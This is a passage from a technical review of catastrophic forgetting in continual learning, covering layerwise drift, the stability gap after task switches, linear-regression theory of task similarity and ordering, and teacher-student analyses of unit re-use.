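In image networks such as ResNet-18, the late layers mostly change more than the early ones. Kim and Han compared a ResNet-18 before and after it learned 500 further ImageNet classes with plain training, and found that CKA similarity was high in the early layers and much lower in the late ones. Trivedi and Melwani found a similar pattern with probes on Split CIFAR-100, where accuracy on the first block held up while accuracy on the last layer fell by 15 points.

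Kim and Han then used this pattern to reduce the computation in DER, a method that adds a complete new network at every step and needs 10.9 billion multiply-and-add operations per image by the end of their sequence. They kept a single frozen copy of the layers below the last block and added only a new last block at each step. This reduced the computation to 3.9 billion operations, and accuracy rose slightly, from 63.8% to 64.7%. With a retrained readout, it rose from 66.9% to 68.4%. Sharing fewer of the lower layers gave smaller gains. Freezing the early layers therefore did not hinder the learning of 500 new classes, though these layers had already trained on 500 others from the same dataset. After a narrower first task, the early layers might be worth changing.

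There is less evidence on transformers, and it is less consistent. In the small vision transformer that Masip and colleagues studied, two earlier layers gained capacity instead of holding steady. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained OpenLlama-3B, a language model with three billion weights, on medical text and measured how far each weight moved relative to its starting value. Early in training, the bottom five layers changed over 1.35 times as much as the top five.

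This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2020 result, although it looks like the reverse, because it concerns weights, and a large change in weights can leave the representation of an old input unchanged. Dividing by the starting value also makes a change to a tiny weight look very large. The two studies are a reason not to assume that the older account carries over to transformers, but neither is a good reason to reject it. A reset experiment on a language model would be a fairer test.

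### Why depth might make drift add up

Each layer takes its input from the layer below, so a change in a low layer is carried to the layers above. If training shrank a feature by 5% in each of ten layers, the feature would reach the top at 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its original strength. Masip and colleagues conjecture that changes compound in this way, and their deeper toy networks did forget more than shallower ones.

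A simpler explanation for drift in the late layers is that they are tuned to the classes in the current task, while early layers detect edges and colors, which nearly any image task can use. Learning a new task therefore requires little change to the early layers and much more to the late ones.

The two explanations make different predictions about the reset test. If the late drift were mostly small early changes adding up, returning the late layers to their old weights wouldn't help much, because their input would still be wrong. It did help, which favors the simpler explanation for two tasks and networks of moderate depth. Compounding could still matter over long sequences or in much deeper networks. (Si and Qin found that drift was faster in later stages even with replay, which either explanation would allow.)

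### The drop after a switch

Scores usually come from checkpoints saved at the end of each task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) instead tested networks after every update. Accuracy on old tasks fell sharply in the first updates after a switch to a new task and then partly recovered, even with replay. They named this the stability gap.

The table of results at the start of this report would not show such a drop. The network there scored 95% on task 1, then 60% on task 1 and 90% on task 2 after training on task 2. If its task 1 accuracy had fallen to 30% shortly after the switch and then recovered to 60%, every entry would be the same, and so would the average accuracy of 75% and the forgetting of 35 points.

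De Lange and colleagues therefore proposed worst-case scores. Average minimum accuracy is the lowest accuracy on each old task at any point after the network learned it, averaged over the old tasks. In the example it is 30%. Worst-case accuracy combines this figure with accuracy on the current task, weighting all tasks equally, so in the example it is the mean of 30% and 90%, or 60%.

These scores depend heavily on how often the networks are tested. The table gives the average minimum accuracy for networks trained with replay on three benchmarks. Mini-DomainNet keeps the same 126 classes and changes the style of the images, from clip art to paintings, photographs and sketches.

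| Network tested every | Split MNIST | Mini-DomainNet | Split MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 73.0% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 10 updates | 77.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| 100 updates | 91.3% | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 updates | 91.3% | 16.5% | 3.6% |

Each task lasted at most 500 updates, so the last row is equivalent to testing only at task boundaries. On Split MNIST, accuracy dropped and mostly recovered within 100 updates, so testing every 100 updates missed the change. On Split MiniImageNet, the network finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but its accuracy on nearly every old task had been close to zero at some point.

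Testing at every update takes a lot of compute. Using fewer test images reduces the compute but makes each measurement noisier, and the minimum of many noisy measurements tends to be too low. On Split MNIST, the average minimum accuracy was 72.3% with the full test sets, 73.0% with 1,000 images per task and 69.4% with 100.

The gap also grows when the tasks differ more. De Lange and colleagues trained networks with replay on three tasks of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the last. When they increased the rotation per task from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

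Language models show something similar on a much longer timescale. When Guo and colleagues trained OpenLlama-3B on medical text, its accuracy on medical questions fell over the first five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and later passed its starting level, while its predictions of medical text improved throughout. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model was gaining medical knowledge while temporarily losing some of its ability to follow instructions. Its accuracy on common-sense questions also dipped and recovered, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish that following instructions was the ability lost.

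A temporary drop in performance matters if people are using the network while it trains. Harun and Kanan (2023), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, call this stability gap a major obstacle to updating large pretrained networks instead of retraining them from scratch, which is the usual but compute-intensive approach.

### Why replay doesn't prevent it

De Lange and colleagues split the gradient into a part that improves the new task and a part that protects the old ones. When training switches to the new task, the network has finished learning the old one, so its error on replayed examples is close to zero, and so is their gradient. The first updates therefore come almost entirely from the new task. The gradient from the replayed examples grows only after these updates have increased the error on them. Performance on the old task then recovers because the network relearns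 it.

Weight anchoring and output distillation have the same weakness. Weight anchoring penalizes distance from the old weights, which is zero when the new task begins. Output distillation compares the network with its previous checkpoint, and the two are identical at that point. Both methods showed the gap in experiments.

The two-feature example from earlier in this report shows the mechanism. The readout is (1, 0), and an old input with features (1, 0) correctly produces 1. A new input with features (0.6, 0.8) should produce −1 but produces 0.6. This time, each gradient descent step uses both inputs, as if all the old data were still available, and the learning rate is 0.5.

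At the first step the old input's error is zero, so only the new input contributes to the update. The readout moves to (0.52, −0.64), and the old output falls from 1 to 0.52. The old input now has an error too, and its gradient pushes the old output back towards 1. The old output is still 0.52 after the second step, then rises to 0.60, 0.67 and 0.74 over the next three, and reaches about 0.91 after ten. It returns to 1 when the readout reaches (1, −2), where both outputs are correct. Tiny steps make the dip shallower, with a low point of about 0.62, but they don't remove it.

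Gradient descent reduced the combined loss at every step, as intended. But the straight line from (1, 0) to (1, −2) was a better route, because the old output stays at exactly 1 along it.

### The objective and the path

Real networks also show the gap when they keep all the earlier data. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on five sets of CIFAR images in turn, adding each new set to all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the first set still fell severely at each switch. Replay can at best imitate training on all the data, so better replay can't close the gap by itself. Hess and colleagues argue that researchers should also change the path that training takes through the space of possible weights. Earlier studies had found that a straight line of low loss often joins the old solution to the new joint one, as in the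 example.

Finding that path during training is harder. Gradient Episodic Memory, the method that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed along with their results table, looks suited to the job. In its simplified form, it compares the current gradient g with the gradient g_old on stored examples, and if the two conflict it removes the conflicting part:

ḡ = g − (g · g_old / g_old · g_old) · g_old

Hess and colleagues combined this rule with replay and found no clear or consistent benefit. On Split MNIST, De Lange and colleagues had found a larger gap with Gradient Episodic Memory than with ordinary replay, and they left the reason open. The two-feature example suggests one difficulty. At the first step g_old is zero, so the rule has nothing to remove, and that step causes most of the damage.

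More recent work changes the size or timing of the first updates. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) raises the weight on new examples gradually from zero instead of switching all at once, which substantially reduced the drop on Split CIFAR-10. In the two-feature example, training on the old input would then correct each small displacement before the next.

In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) imitate the way a burst of noradrenaline in the brain temporarily makes neurons respond more strongly. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights by a gain that jumps when the network meets unexpected errors and then decays. A higher gain speeds up learning, which could widen the stability gap, but it also changes how the loss responds to the weights the network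 actually uses. They found that this softened the sharp rise in sensitivity at a task switch. The gap shrank on versions of MNIST, CIFAR and mini-ImageNet, all with full access to old data. The gap persisted under plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum (which carries part of each update into the next) and Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight), so momentum may worsen the overshoot but isn't needed to produce it.

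The newest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained four standard algorithms on simple balancing problems, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Each new task kept the same physics and rewards but applied a different random rotation or reflection to the four numbers describing the cart and pole. The programs kept practicing all earlier tasks, and the researchers tested them every 15 steps early in each task, with 50 random seeds per algorithm. Performance dropped sharply after at least one task switch for all four algorithms.

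Pusch and colleagues also tested the straight lines between checkpoints. For SAC and a variant of it for discrete actions, performance along the line stayed close to that at the checkpoints, so training had taken a worse route than necessary. For DQN and DDPG, performance also dropped along the line, and for DQN this drop was at least as large as the one during training. A good straight path is therefore common but not guaranteed. They didn't test curved paths, which might work where the straight one fails.

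### Where the drop happens

The stability gap can be located in the network as well as in time. Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 with replay. Throughout training, they classified the same test images both with the ordinary head and by choosing the class with the nearest average representation. Both methods used the same representations, so any difference in accuracy came from the head. The researchers measured the gap as the largest drop in accuracy on an old task, as a share of its accuracy before training switched to the new task.

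| Benchmark | Gap with the ordinary head | Gap with the nearest class average |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 54.0% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet100, 5 tasks | 61.6% | 28.8% |
| ImageNet100, 10 tasks | 49.2% | 12.1% |

Most of the temporary loss is therefore a form of readout misalignment. This agrees with the 2020 finding that damage concentrates near the output.

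The smaller gap depended partly on recomputing the class averages from all the old training data at each test, which let them follow the representation as it moved. With averages from a limited store of old images, the gap on the CIFAR-100 tasks rose to about 24% and 25%, still well below the head's. Łapacz and colleagues also tested only once per pass through the data, or about every 80 updates on the five-task CIFAR-100 sequence. On Split MNIST, a whole drop and recovery could fit between two such tests, so a brief disturbance of the representation may have gone unrecorded. Their experiments also added new classes to the head at every switch. Mini-DomainNet and the balancing problems showed a gap without any new classes or actions, so competition from new classes can't be the whole cause.

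Most measurements of drift have the same limitation. Studies that compare checkpoints from the ends of tasks, whether with CKA, probes or crosscoders, can't distinguish a representation that barely moved from one that moved a long way and came back. Masip and colleagues suggest following individual features around task switches. A simpler start would be to save a checkpoint every few updates for the first hundred or so after a switch, and run the probe set through each.

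## Task similarity and forgetting in linear models

How much a network forgets also depends on how the old and new tasks are related. De Lange and colleagues found a deeper drop when they rotated the digits further from one task to the next. But in linear regression, the simplest model in which theorists can calculate forgetting exactly, forgetting often does not increase as tasks become less alike.

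In linear regression, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and the loss is the squared error. Training has an exact solution, so theorists can calculate forgetting instead of measuring it. The frozen-feature model is linear regression with a layer's features as the inputs.

The other reason to start with linear models is that very wide networks behave much like them. A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, but the relationship is nearly linear for small enough changes in the weights, and the wider the network, the less each weight has to move to fit the data. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that training an infinitely wide network amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features. Each weight has one feature, the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The overlap between two inputs' features is called the neural tangent kernel, or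 NTK. Researchers dispute how well this describes networks of practical size, whose features do change during training, as the next section discusses.

### Learning as projection

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, built their theory on a geometric view of training. If a task has fewer independent inputs than the model has weights, infinitely many weight settings fit it perfectly. Together they form a line, a plane or a flat set of higher dimension. Gradient descent starts from the weights that the previous task left behind, and each step adds multiples of the current inputs to them. The weights therefore move only in directions that the inputs span, and those directions are at right angles to the solution set. Training to convergence ends at the solution nearest the starting point, which is the projection of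 the starting weights onto the set:

w_t = w_{t−1} + X⁺(y − Xw_{t−1})

The rows of X are the current task's inputs, and y contains their targets. The pseudoinverse X⁺ maps the remaining errors to the smallest weight change that removes them.

Now suppose that a single weight vector w* solves every task. The formula then simplifies to

w_t − w* = P_t(w_{t−1} − w*)

where P_t deletes the part of a vector that lies along the current task's inputs and keeps the rest. Projection can't lengthen a vector, so no task ever moves the weights further from w*. In the two-feature example from earlier in this report, where (1, −2) solves both tasks, training on the new input brought the readout from a distance of 2 to a distance of 1.2. But the loss on the old task depends only on the part of the remaining error that lies along the old input, and that part grew from 0 to 0.96. The model got closer to the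 joint solution and worse at the old task in the same step.

It is reasonable to assume that one set of weights can solve all the tasks when a model has far more weights than data points. This assumption excludes tasks that contradict each other, where learning the new answer means giving up the old one.

### Two tasks at an angle

In the simplest case, each task has one input of length 1, and the angle between the two inputs is t. Let the old input be (1, 0) and the new one (cos t, sin t), and let w* have length 1. After the first task, the error has no component along the old input. The error is largest when w* is (0, 1), which makes it (0, −1).

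The model's output on the new input is then wrong by sin t. Correcting it moves the weights a distance of sin t along the new input, and since the overlap between the two inputs is cos t, the old output changes by sin t · cos t. The loss on the old task goes from zero to

cos²t · sin²t

which is 0.03 at 10 degrees, 0.25 at 45 degrees and 0.03 again at 80 degrees.

When features are frozen, the change in an old output is the overlap between the old and new inputs times the error on the new task. As the tasks become more similar, the overlap grows but the error shrinks. If the tasks are nearly the same, the model already does well on the new one, so it has little to correct. If they are nearly at right angles, the error is large, but correcting it hardly changes the old output. At 45 degrees, the error is still sizeable and much of the correction affects the old task.

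The angle determines only the maximum possible forgetting, and how much of that maximum occurs depends on the targets. If w* were (1, 0), training on the first task would bring the weights to w*, and training on the second would not change them.

Two tasks with several inputs have a list of angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction spanned by one task's inputs and a direction spanned by the other's. The next is the smallest among directions at right angles to those already used, and so on. Evron and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss on the old task is the largest value of cos²t · sin²t, where t ranges over the principal angles. Their figure is half as large because they average over both tasks, and the loss on the second is zero. The model forgets nothing, whatever the targets, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.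 So two tasks that share half their directions, with the other half at right angles, don't interfere even though they partly overlap.

If the model alternates between the two tasks and has trained k times in total, the worst-case loss on the old task is (cos²t)^(k−1) · sin²t, so the angle t that maximizes this loss changes with k.

| Angle between tasks | Loss on old task after one round | After five rounds |
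|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| 18° | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| 45° | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| 80° | 0.029 | below 0.001 |

Dissimilar tasks cause forgetting early, but the model recovers fast because each projection removes much of the remaining error. Similar tasks cause little forgetting at first, but the model barely improves. After k rounds, the worst angle t between the tasks satisfies sin²t = 1/k, so it shrinks toward zero as k grows, and the loss at that angle falls roughly as 1/(ek), where e ≈ 2.72. The distance to the joint solution w* has no such bound and can shrink arbitrarily slowly if the angle is small enough. The weights can stay far from w* while the model answers both tasks almost correctly, because the remaining weight error lies in a direction that has little effect on the output for either task's input.

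### The overlap matrix

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* that the risk of forgetting increases with the overlap between tasks. They summarized the relation between two tasks in a matrix whose singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the tasks' feature subspaces. A singular value of 1 means that both tasks use the same direction, and a value of 0 means a right angle. They based their argument on an upper bound on forgetting that increases with the largest singular value.

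Evron and colleagues found that, for two tasks, the two analyses start from the same exact expression, apart from a factor of a half, and disagree because the upper bound on forgetting is loose. In their example, the first task has one input, (1, 0, 0, 0), and the second has that input plus (0, 1, 0, 0). Learning the second task can't cause any forgetting because it contains the first, but the largest overlap is 1 and the upper bound is 0.25.

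The limit uses only the largest overlap, but in this example the model has nothing to correct in the direction where the overlap is large. All the correction is along the second input, which the first task doesn't use. The informal argument also leaves out that the correction shrinks as tasks become more alike. If the correction had a fixed size, more overlap would mean more forgetting. After many rounds of repetition, similar tasks do cause the most forgetting. When each task is learned only once, forgetting depends on both the overlap and the size of the correction.

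### When the second task is random

Researchers who build a benchmark rarely choose the angle between two tasks. They often make the second task by randomly scrambling the first one's inputs and keeping the labels. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a version of this setup in which both task similarity and the number of weights can vary.

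The model has p weights, and the first task's inputs span d independent directions. The second task keeps the same targets but randomly rotates the inputs within a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace, leaving the other p − m dimensions unchanged. The fraction a = m/p measures dissimilarity, from 0 when the tasks are identical to 1 when the rotation affects every dimension. The quantity b = 1 − d/p measures overparameterization. It is near 1 when there are far more weights than data directions, and 0 at the interpolation threshold, where d = p and the task has a single solution.

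Goldfarb and colleagues proved that the average forgetting over random rotations, for the worst possible first-task data and relative to the scale of the data and the first task's solution, is

a · [2 + b(a³ − 6a² + 11a − 8) + b²(−5a³ + 22a² − 30a + 12) + b³(5a³ − 18a² + 20a − 6)]

plus a term that vanishes as p grows. The formula becomes much simpler at the two extremes. With extreme overparameterization (b = 1) it reduces to a²(1 − a)², which peaks at 0.0625 when the rotation affects half the dimensions. At the interpolation threshold (b = 0) it reduces to 2a, so the least similar tasks cause the most forgetting.

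We can recover a²(1 − a)² from the earlier product of overlap and error. Take a single input of length 1 with target 1, and start from zero weights. In a space with very many dimensions, the overlap between the input and its rotated copy is 1 − a, because the untouched part still matches and the rotated part ends up at right angles to where it was. The model therefore outputs 1 − a on the new input, an error of a. Fixing it changes the old output by a(1 − a), and squaring gives the formula. (The peak of 0.0625 isn't directly comparable with the 0.25 at 45 degrees, because the two papers scale the loss differently and here the new task has to repeat the old targets.)

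The threshold result arises because a task with as many data directions as weights has only one solution. The model ends up there wherever it started, so it keeps nothing of the first task. Forgetting is then the squared distance between the first solution and its rotated copy, which averages 2a. No weight setting solves both tasks in this case, so mixed training couldn't bring the loss to zero either.

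Putting numbers into the full formula shows how many weights it takes for the pattern to change.

| Weights per data direction | Forgetting, half the dimensions rotated | Forgetting, all rotated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With ten weights per data direction, forgetting is still worse for the fully rotated task than for the half-rotated one. Adding more weights drives forgetting toward zero for the fully rotated task, but it stays at about 0.06 for the half-rotated task however large the model gets, so overparameterization alone doesn't prevent forgetting.

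Goldfarb and colleagues reconcile the threshold result, in which the most dissimilar tasks are the worst, with the 45-degree result by explaining that the latter concerns the actual angle between two fixed tasks, while a random rotation leaves that angle to chance. Suppose each task has one input, and complete scrambling turns the original input in a random direction. In two dimensions, the new direction lies on average about 45 degrees from the original, which is the worst angle. In p dimensions, the typical cosine is about 1/√p, so with thousands of dimensions the new direction is almost at right angles to the original and does hardly any harm.

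In simulations with random data, the error on new examples followed the pattern the theorem predicts for training loss. With 3,000 weights, the model forgot most at intermediate similarity, and with 500 it forgot most when the tasks were least alike.

Goldfarb and colleagues then tested neural networks on a version of permuted MNIST, a benchmark that shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits. They shuffled only a square in the center of each 28-by-28 image, using the same shuffle for every image in a task, and varied the size of the square. A two-layer network with 400 hidden neurons forgot most when the square was between 16 and 24 pixels wide, covering a third to three-quarters of the image. In a network with 20 hidden neurons, which could still fit its training data, the peak was much flatter, and intermediate squares caused about as much forgetting as shuffling the whole image. The pattern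 was the same for handwritten letters, with networks of 400 and 40 hidden neurons.

The small network moved in the predicted direction but didn't reach the steady rise that the theory gives at the threshold. The match is loose because width is not the same as b. Adding weights to the linear model adds input dimensions, which push random tasks toward right angles, while adding hidden neurons to the network leaves the image at 784 pixels. There is some evidence for a link through the NTK, since the overlap between the NTK features of original and shuffled digits fell steadily as the square grew.

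### The order of many tasks

With more than two tasks, the order matters, and a bad order can make a model forget almost everything. For example, a model with two weights might learn a series of tasks whose solutions form lines through w*, each turned one degree from the previous line. Suppose that after the first task the error has length 1 and lies along the first line. Each new task projects the error onto the next line, which reduces its squared length by only 0.03%. After 90 more tasks, the squared length is still 0.97, but the error is now perpendicular to the first line, so the loss on the first task is 0.97 out of a possible 1. Going straight from the first task to the last would have removed the error entirely.

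Just after each switch to a new task, the loss on the previous task is only about 0.0003. The model also does almost perfectly on each new task before training on it, so doing well on the next task doesn't show that it has retained the old ones. Evron and colleagues used a fan of this kind, with most of the tasks bunched near the beginning, to prove that the average loss over all earlier tasks can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. If the tasks are at right angles to each other, the model forgets nothing but gets no head start on new tasks.

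If the tasks repeat, the model eventually learns them all. For T tasks in a fixed cycle, Evron and colleagues proved that the worst-case forgetting after k tasks, counting repeats, is at least T²/(24ek) and at most T²/√k. A second upper bound falls faster, as 1/k, but grows with the number of weights. In 2023, Mark Kong and colleagues proved an upper bound of order T³/k, which does not depend on the number of weights.

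Drawing each task at random from the collection works better. The 2022 paper's limit for random order had no factor of T² but still grew with the number of weights, which makes it useless for very large models. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed this dependence in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* by treating each task as a single training step. The gradient of half the squared distance from the current weights to a task's solution set points directly away from the nearest solution, and its length equals the distance to that solution. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 therefore lands exactly on that solution. This makes learning a task to convergence one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with tasks in place of randomly drawn examples. It is also one step of an algorithm that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving systems of equations one at a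 time.

Forgetting is low on average over the run. By Pythagoras's theorem, training on a task reduces the squared error by exactly the squared distance, before training, from the weights to that task's solutions. If the squared error starts at 1, the reductions over k steps add up to at most 1, so they average at most 1/k. But the last step, which produces the final model, could be worse than the average.

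Closing that gap took until 2026. In 2025, Evron and colleagues proved that the loss after the last step falls at least as fast as k^(−1/4), and Amit Attia and colleagues improved this to k^(−1/2). In April 2026, Dereziński and Dong reached k^(−3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* and found that their method could improve the rate only slightly further. Two months later, they published a proof of 1/k, the best possible rate, in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*. For k = 10,000 tasks, these bounds are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, ignoring constants.

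Two AI models found the final proof. Gemini connected the problem to a branch of functional analysis, but its argument had gaps. Dereziński and Dong wrote up Gemini's idea for ChatGPT, which proved the missing inequality. Removing one task from a series of k + 1 independent random draws leaves an ordinary series of k draws, so the expected difference between k and k + 1 draws is the average effect of deleting one task. The effects of all k + 1 possible deletions add up to at most 3 for any tasks, so their average is at most 3/(k + 1).

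With the data and the shared solution scaled to unit size, the expected loss averaged over all tasks is at most 3/(k + 1) after k random draws, for any number of weights and tasks. For a collection of 128 tasks, the worst fixed cycle forgets at least 80 times as much as this. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, October 2026) gives a simpler proof of the 1/k rate and shows that nearly the same rate holds for any smooth convex loss (one without local minima to get stuck in), provided that one weight setting minimizes the loss on every example.

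The 1/k proofs assume independent draws, so a task can come up more than once, but random order also helps without repeats. Evron and colleagues proved in the 2025 paper that after one pass through T tasks in shuffled order, the expected forgetting is at most of order T^(−1/4), and of order 1/T if the model has few weights. Forgetting on the fan of tasks above would therefore shrink toward zero as the fan grew if the tasks were shuffled. Choosing the order by a rule can prevent this decline. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) gives a set of d − 1 tasks for a model with d weights on which such an order leaves forgetting of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d) after the whole sequence, a bound that approaches 1/8 as the number of tasks grows.

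## Task similarity in networks that learn their features

The linear models in the last section use fixed features, so the angle between two tasks is set before training begins. But a neural network learns its features, so how close two tasks are in its representation depends on what it has already trained on. Ramasesh and colleagues noticed this in 2020, when two of their experiments on the same photographs gave seemingly contradictory results.

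### Animals and vehicles

Learning a similar task caused less forgetting in one experiment and more in another. In the first, networks learned to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as deer and dogs, and then learned two more. They forgot the first pair less when the new pair was also animals (cats and horses) than when it was vehicles (planes and cars). In the second, a network learned four classes (deer, dogs, ships and trucks) and then cats and horses. It lost more accuracy on deer and dogs than on ships and trucks. Both results held for several choices of classes and three kinds of network, except that VGG lost about as much accuracy on trucks as on the animals.

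Ramasesh and colleagues explain this by what the first task required. Learning only to tell deer from dogs doesn't train a network to represent vehicles and animals differently. At first, it therefore gives all the new images fairly similar representations, with the vehicles only slightly further from the old classes than the cats and horses are. A network that has learned ships and trucks alongside deer and dogs already represents animals and vehicles very differently, so training on cats hardly disturbs trucks. If forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity, the two networks are on opposite sides of the peak. The first forgets more as the new task gets less similar, and the second forgets less.

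An explanation like this could fit almost any result, since nobody had measured where the peak was, but it does predict that teaching a network to keep unfamiliar images apart should reduce forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues added a third category, "other", to the first task and filled it with images from CIFAR-10 classes that appeared in neither task. The network then forgot less.

They also varied the similarity directly, starting from a network trained with the "other" category. Each image in the second stage was a weighted average of a first-task image and a new one, with the labels averaged in the same proportions. The second stage ranged from a repeat of the first task to an entirely new one, and forgetting was worst in between.

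The blending experiment is the best evidence for the peak in real networks, but it changes the inputs and the labels together, so it can't show which of them matters. It also uses images that are half dog and half truck. Theorists use artificial tasks to study similarity more precisely.

### Tasks defined by a teacher

In the teacher-student method, each task is defined by a small network with fixed random weights, called the teacher. Researchers train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs on random inputs. Because they choose the teachers' weights, they can set the similarity between two tasks to any value.

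In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a student network on two teacher networks in turn. Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, so the student could learn both tasks perfectly by using one unit for each. The student had a separate head for each task, but the tasks shared the weights into its hidden units. Every training step used a new random input, so the student could not memorize its data.

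The student has 20,000 shared weights when the input has 10,000 dimensions. Lee, Goldt and Saxe showed that a few overlaps between weight vectors are enough to predict its error, where an overlap is a dot product divided by the number of input dimensions.

| Symbol | Overlap between | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Q | the student's own units | changes |
| R | the student's units and the first teacher | changes |
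| U | the student's units and the second teacher | changes |
| T | the units within a teacher | fixed |
| V | the two teachers | fixed, sets the task similarity |

The overlaps suffice because an input affects the error only through the weighted sums that the student and teacher units compute from it. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution, so these sums are also normally distributed, and the overlaps are their variances and covariances. The average error therefore depends only on the overlaps and the head weights.

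The overlaps also determine how they themselves will change. For the overlap R between a student unit and the first teacher, during training on that teacher,

dR/dτ = −α · h · ⟨g′(λ) · Δ · ρ⟩

Here τ is the number of steps divided by the number of input dimensions, α is the learning rate, h is the unit's head weight, λ and ρ are the weighted sums in the student's unit and the teacher's unit, g′ is the slope of the activation function, and Δ is the output minus the target. The angle brackets denote an average over inputs, which again depends only on the overlaps and head weights. Similar equations hold for the other quantities. Together they form a closed system, meaning that the equations depend only on the 11 changing numbers they track (three for Q, two each for R and U, and four head weights). The solutions matched simulated training closely.

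The student forgot far more at intermediate values of V than at either extreme. When the teachers were at right angles (V = 0), its error on the first task stayed low for a while after the switch and then rose a little. When the teachers were identical (V = 1), the error rose quickly because the new head started out random, but it soon fell and settled at a low level.

Just after the switch, students learned the second task faster if the two teachers were more alike. Later, all of them reached a plateau, and only those with nearly unrelated teachers got past it. A student starting from random weights would have learned the second task without difficulty, so in this model, learning a similar task first hurt in the long run.

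### Re-using a unit or activating a spare one

A year later, *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) proposed a mechanism for the peak. The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that people who have only a hammer are tempted to treat everything as a nail.

After the first task, one of the student's two units is aligned with the first teacher and the other is nearly inactive. Ideally, only the nearly inactive unit would be trained on the second task, which would cause no forgetting however similar the teachers are. But gradient descent makes whatever changes reduce the current error. If the teachers are somewhat alike, the trained unit already produces part of the right answer, and turning it further towards the new teacher reduces the error immediately.

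Whether this does much harm depends on how far the unit turns and how much each bit of turning costs. Suppose the unit turned all the way to the second teacher while the old head stayed the same. With the activation function used in the 2021 paper, the error on the first task would be

1/3 − (2/π) · arcsin(V/2)

which is 0.33 for teachers at right angles, 0.17 at V = 0.5 and 0 for identical teachers. (A network that always output zero would have an error of 0.17.) The cost of re-use therefore falls as the tasks become more alike, while the tendency to re-use rises. Forgetting is low at one end because the student hardly re-uses the unit, and at the other because re-use is nearly free. This closely resembles the product of overlap and error that produced the peak in the linear models.

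The equations support this account. The more similar the teachers were, the faster the trained unit changed just after the switch, and the more slowly the spare unit changed. Lee and colleagues also looked for the effect in a two-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using blended tasks like those of 2020. They measured each unit's importance by how much test error rose when they silenced it. The first task relied mostly on one or two units, and the more alike the tasks were, the more the second task relied on those same units.

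Replay worked poorly for moderately similar tasks, even when the student saw one old example for every new one. Resetting the student's weights to random values at the switch and then training on both tasks gave lower error on both than continuing from the solution to the first task.

Lee and colleagues assume that units specialize, and they say it is not yet established how widely their explanation applies. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a conflicting result in teacher-student models trained either in full or with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. When the units had not specialized, forgetting peaked at intermediate task similarity. When they had, forgetting fell steadily as the tasks became more alike, the opposite of what we would expect from the re-use account. That comparison was between runs that transferred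 equally well to the second task, which might explain part of the difference.

### Same features, different answers

Two tasks can be similar in which features they need or in how they use them. Classifying digits as odd or even and classifying them as small or large could both use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same readout. A teacher with one hidden unit has almost no readout to vary, so Lee, Goldt and Saxe used teachers with 1,000 hidden units and a student with 250. They relied on simulations because they had no simple equations for this case.

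They found that the effect of task similarity on forgetting depends on when forgetting is measured. Right after the switch to the new task, higher readout similarity made forgetting faster. Peak forgetting was lowest for tasks with unrelated features and identical readouts, and highest in a narrow band of tasks that were very similar but not the same. By the end of training, forgetting was lowest for identical tasks and highest at more moderate similarity. Nearly identical tasks can therefore cause a large temporary error that later training repairs, much as in the stability gap. For most fixed values of either feature or readout similarity, forgetting was still greatest at an intermediate value of the other.

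Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, found a linear model simple enough to solve exactly. A short list of hidden numbers s generates both the input, x = As, and the target, y = Bs, and the student learns a single weight matrix that maps x to y. Feature similarity, a, is the correlation between the entries of A in the two tasks, and readout similarity, b, is the same for B. If the input has many more dimensions than s, then on average

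transfer = a(2b − a)

retention = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

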